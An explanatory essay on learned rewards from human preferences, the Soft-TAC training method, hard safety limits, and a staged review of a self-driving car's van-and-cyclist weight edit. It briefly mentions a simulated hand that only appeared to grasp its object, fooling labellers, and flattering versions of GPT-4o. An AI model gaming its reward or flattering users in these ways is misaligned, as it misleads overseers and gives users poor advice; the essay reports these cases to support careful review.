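A learned reward comes from a model fitted to people's choices between trajectories, not from a formula written for the task. OpenAI trained such a model on choices between GPT-2's continuations. The standard method assumes that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability e^G₁/(e^G₁ + e^G₂), where G₁ and G₂ are the trajectories' total rewards. If G₁ is 2 and G₂ is 1, the probability is about 73%. The model is trained to maximize the probability of people's actual choices.

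*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also turns its score into a training method, Soft-TAC, which maximises the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and −1 if they preferred trajectory 2. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, and α sets how quickly it does so. This limits the damage from a mistaken label. If the reward model disagrees with a label by 10 points, the standard method's error measure is about 10, and if it disagrees by 100 points, the measure is about 100. With α at 1, the corresponding measure for Soft-TAC is about 2 in both cases. In three simulated tasks, its rewards worked as well as the standard method's or better, and in Gran Turismo they produced more clearly different driving styles.

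*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* proves that, for very large α and under certain assumptions, random labelling errors do not change the best reward if labels for any given pair are wrong less than half the time. This result does not cover mistakes that most labellers share. For example, more labels would not have revealed that the simulated hand only appeared to grasp its object.

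### Who reviews the prompt and the preferences

Developers who use these methods still make choices that affect what the system is trained to do. Ma and colleagues chose the instruction, the comments and the limits on contact with other cars. Deleting "and maintaining good sportsmanship" could change the resulting reward as much as lowering a collision penalty. Someone who collects preferences decides which trajectories people compare, who compares them and what instructions they get. If that person removes every clip with a cyclist, the reward model may learn nothing about cyclists. A company that reviews only changes to reward weights would miss both the deleted phrase and the removed clips.

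The move to prompts and preferences can still make review easier, because far more people can judge whether a car should have waited behind a cyclist than whether w should be 50 or 55. A team can also hold back some comparisons and check how well the reward model predicts them.

A reviewer can't read the crash penalty in a neural network with millions of parameters and convert it into kilometres per crash. She would have to estimate the penalty by running many drives through the network. Reward code written by a language model has visible terms and weights, so anyone can still compare the score of a drive that crashes halfway with that of a car that stays parked, as Knox and colleagues did.

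### Limits outside the objective

For a few outcomes, a developer may want a limit that no weight can override. The planner first discards every path that breaks the limit, then chooses the lowest-cost path from the rest. Suppose the car must stay at least 1.5 metres from any person, and passing the cyclist would leave only 1.2 metres. With w at 50, passing has the lower cost, but the planner has already discarded that path, so the car waits. No later edit to w can make it pass, so reviewers don't have to re-examine this case every time someone tunes the weights.

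The limit can be inconvenient on a narrow road, where the car may follow a cyclist for several kilometres. It can also make the car less safe. If a lorry drifts towards the car and the only escape route passes 1.4 metres from the cyclist, the limit forbids a manoeuvre that might have hurt nobody. The developer can add an exception for emergencies, but then she has to define an emergency, which requires new thresholds. She also has to decide what the car does when no permitted path remains, since stopping isn't always safe.

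A limit works only for people the car has detected, and someone still has to choose the 1.5 metres by hand. Changing that number needs at least as much review as changing w.

Software can block a learned policy from taking forbidden actions after training. The developer can also limit how often an event may happen during training, such as one crash per 100,000 kilometres. The training algorithm then raises the crash penalty until the policy meets the limit. People can discuss an acceptable crash rate more easily than a penalty of 3.0 points. However, the limit holds only on average and only in the simulator.

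### A step-by-step check of the van-and-cyclist edit

Suppose the developer wants to cut w from 60 to 50 and check the edit. She starts by writing down its intended effect: the car will pass parked vans that it used to wait behind, and will treat everything else as before. The second part matters more for the review because it defines which changes count as faults. This step doesn't establish whether the aim is a good one, since Tesla could have described its rolling stops just as accurately.

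Next she calculates which decisions the edit changes. A decision changes when the edit moves w across a switching value, which is (c − a)/b if the penalty is c for waiting and a + bw for passing. The last two scenes in the table are new and use invented figures.

| Scene | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | Switches at | w = 60 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 30 | 4 + 0.5w | 52 | waits | passes |
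| Cyclist | 20 | 3 + 0.3w | 56.7 | waits | passes |
| Traffic cones | 25 | 5 + 0.25w | 80 | passes | passes |
| Pedestrian beside a car | 40 | 6 + 0.8w | 42.5 | waits | waits |

The cyclist's row contradicts the intended effect, so the edit fails. With thousands of recorded scenes, a program could list the changed decisions, and the developer would only have to watch those. She would still miss any situation the recordings don't contain. She also needs a simulator to see what happens after the first changed decision, because the recording shows only what followed when the real car waited.

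If cyclists have a weight of 60 and vans a weight of 50, only the van's row changes. But the new version depends on the car telling the two apart. Uber's software in Tempe changed its classification of one woman several times in a few seconds. The developer should therefore add scenes in which the car mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle.

Her planner needs no training, but if the weights belonged to a training reward, she would have to retrain the policy. Training involves random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. She should train several policies with different seeds on both the old reward and the new one, or she might mistake luck for an effect of the edit. The Moon-landing study used five seeds per reward. If a fault appears in one training run out of five on average, she has about a 67% chance of seeing it with five seeds. More seeds won't reveal a fault that appears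 only in a larger network or after longer training, so she should test with the network and training length planned for the release.

The next test uses cases that nobody looked at during tuning. If the car handles 300 new encounters with cyclists without a fault, the engineer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in such encounters is below 1%. That may not be low enough for a large fleet. If the new cases come from the same streets as the old ones, they may have the same gaps. And if she keeps editing the weights until the car passes, the cases no longer count as new.

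The engineer then releases the software to a few vehicles, which limits the harm from whatever the earlier steps missed. A small release can reveal frequent faults but will probably miss rare ones. Waymo's cars received about one citation for passing a school bus per 13,000 vehicle-days of operation. At that rate, a two-week trial with 100 cars, or 1,400 vehicle-days, would have had only about a one in ten chance of producing even one citation.

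Monitoring continues after the full release. The developer should choose the measures in advance, including at least one that the edit was not supposed to change. Here she could track the minutes the car spends behind parked vans and the gap it leaves when passing cyclists. Less time behind vans would not make up for passing cyclists too closely, just as users' approval of GPT-4o did not show that its advice was good. Monitoring misses anything that the car fails to detect or that nobody thought to measure. Someone also has to act on the data. Waymo's system recorded the first known school-bus case before the company recognised what it meant.

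Finally, she needs a quick way to restore the old weights, a threshold for doing so, and a named person who can decide without waiting for a meeting. For this edit, going back to 60 would be fairly safe, because the car would only get stuck behind vans again. But a rollback can't undo an injury, and it doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault, as happened when OpenAI replaced one flattering version of GPT-4o with another.
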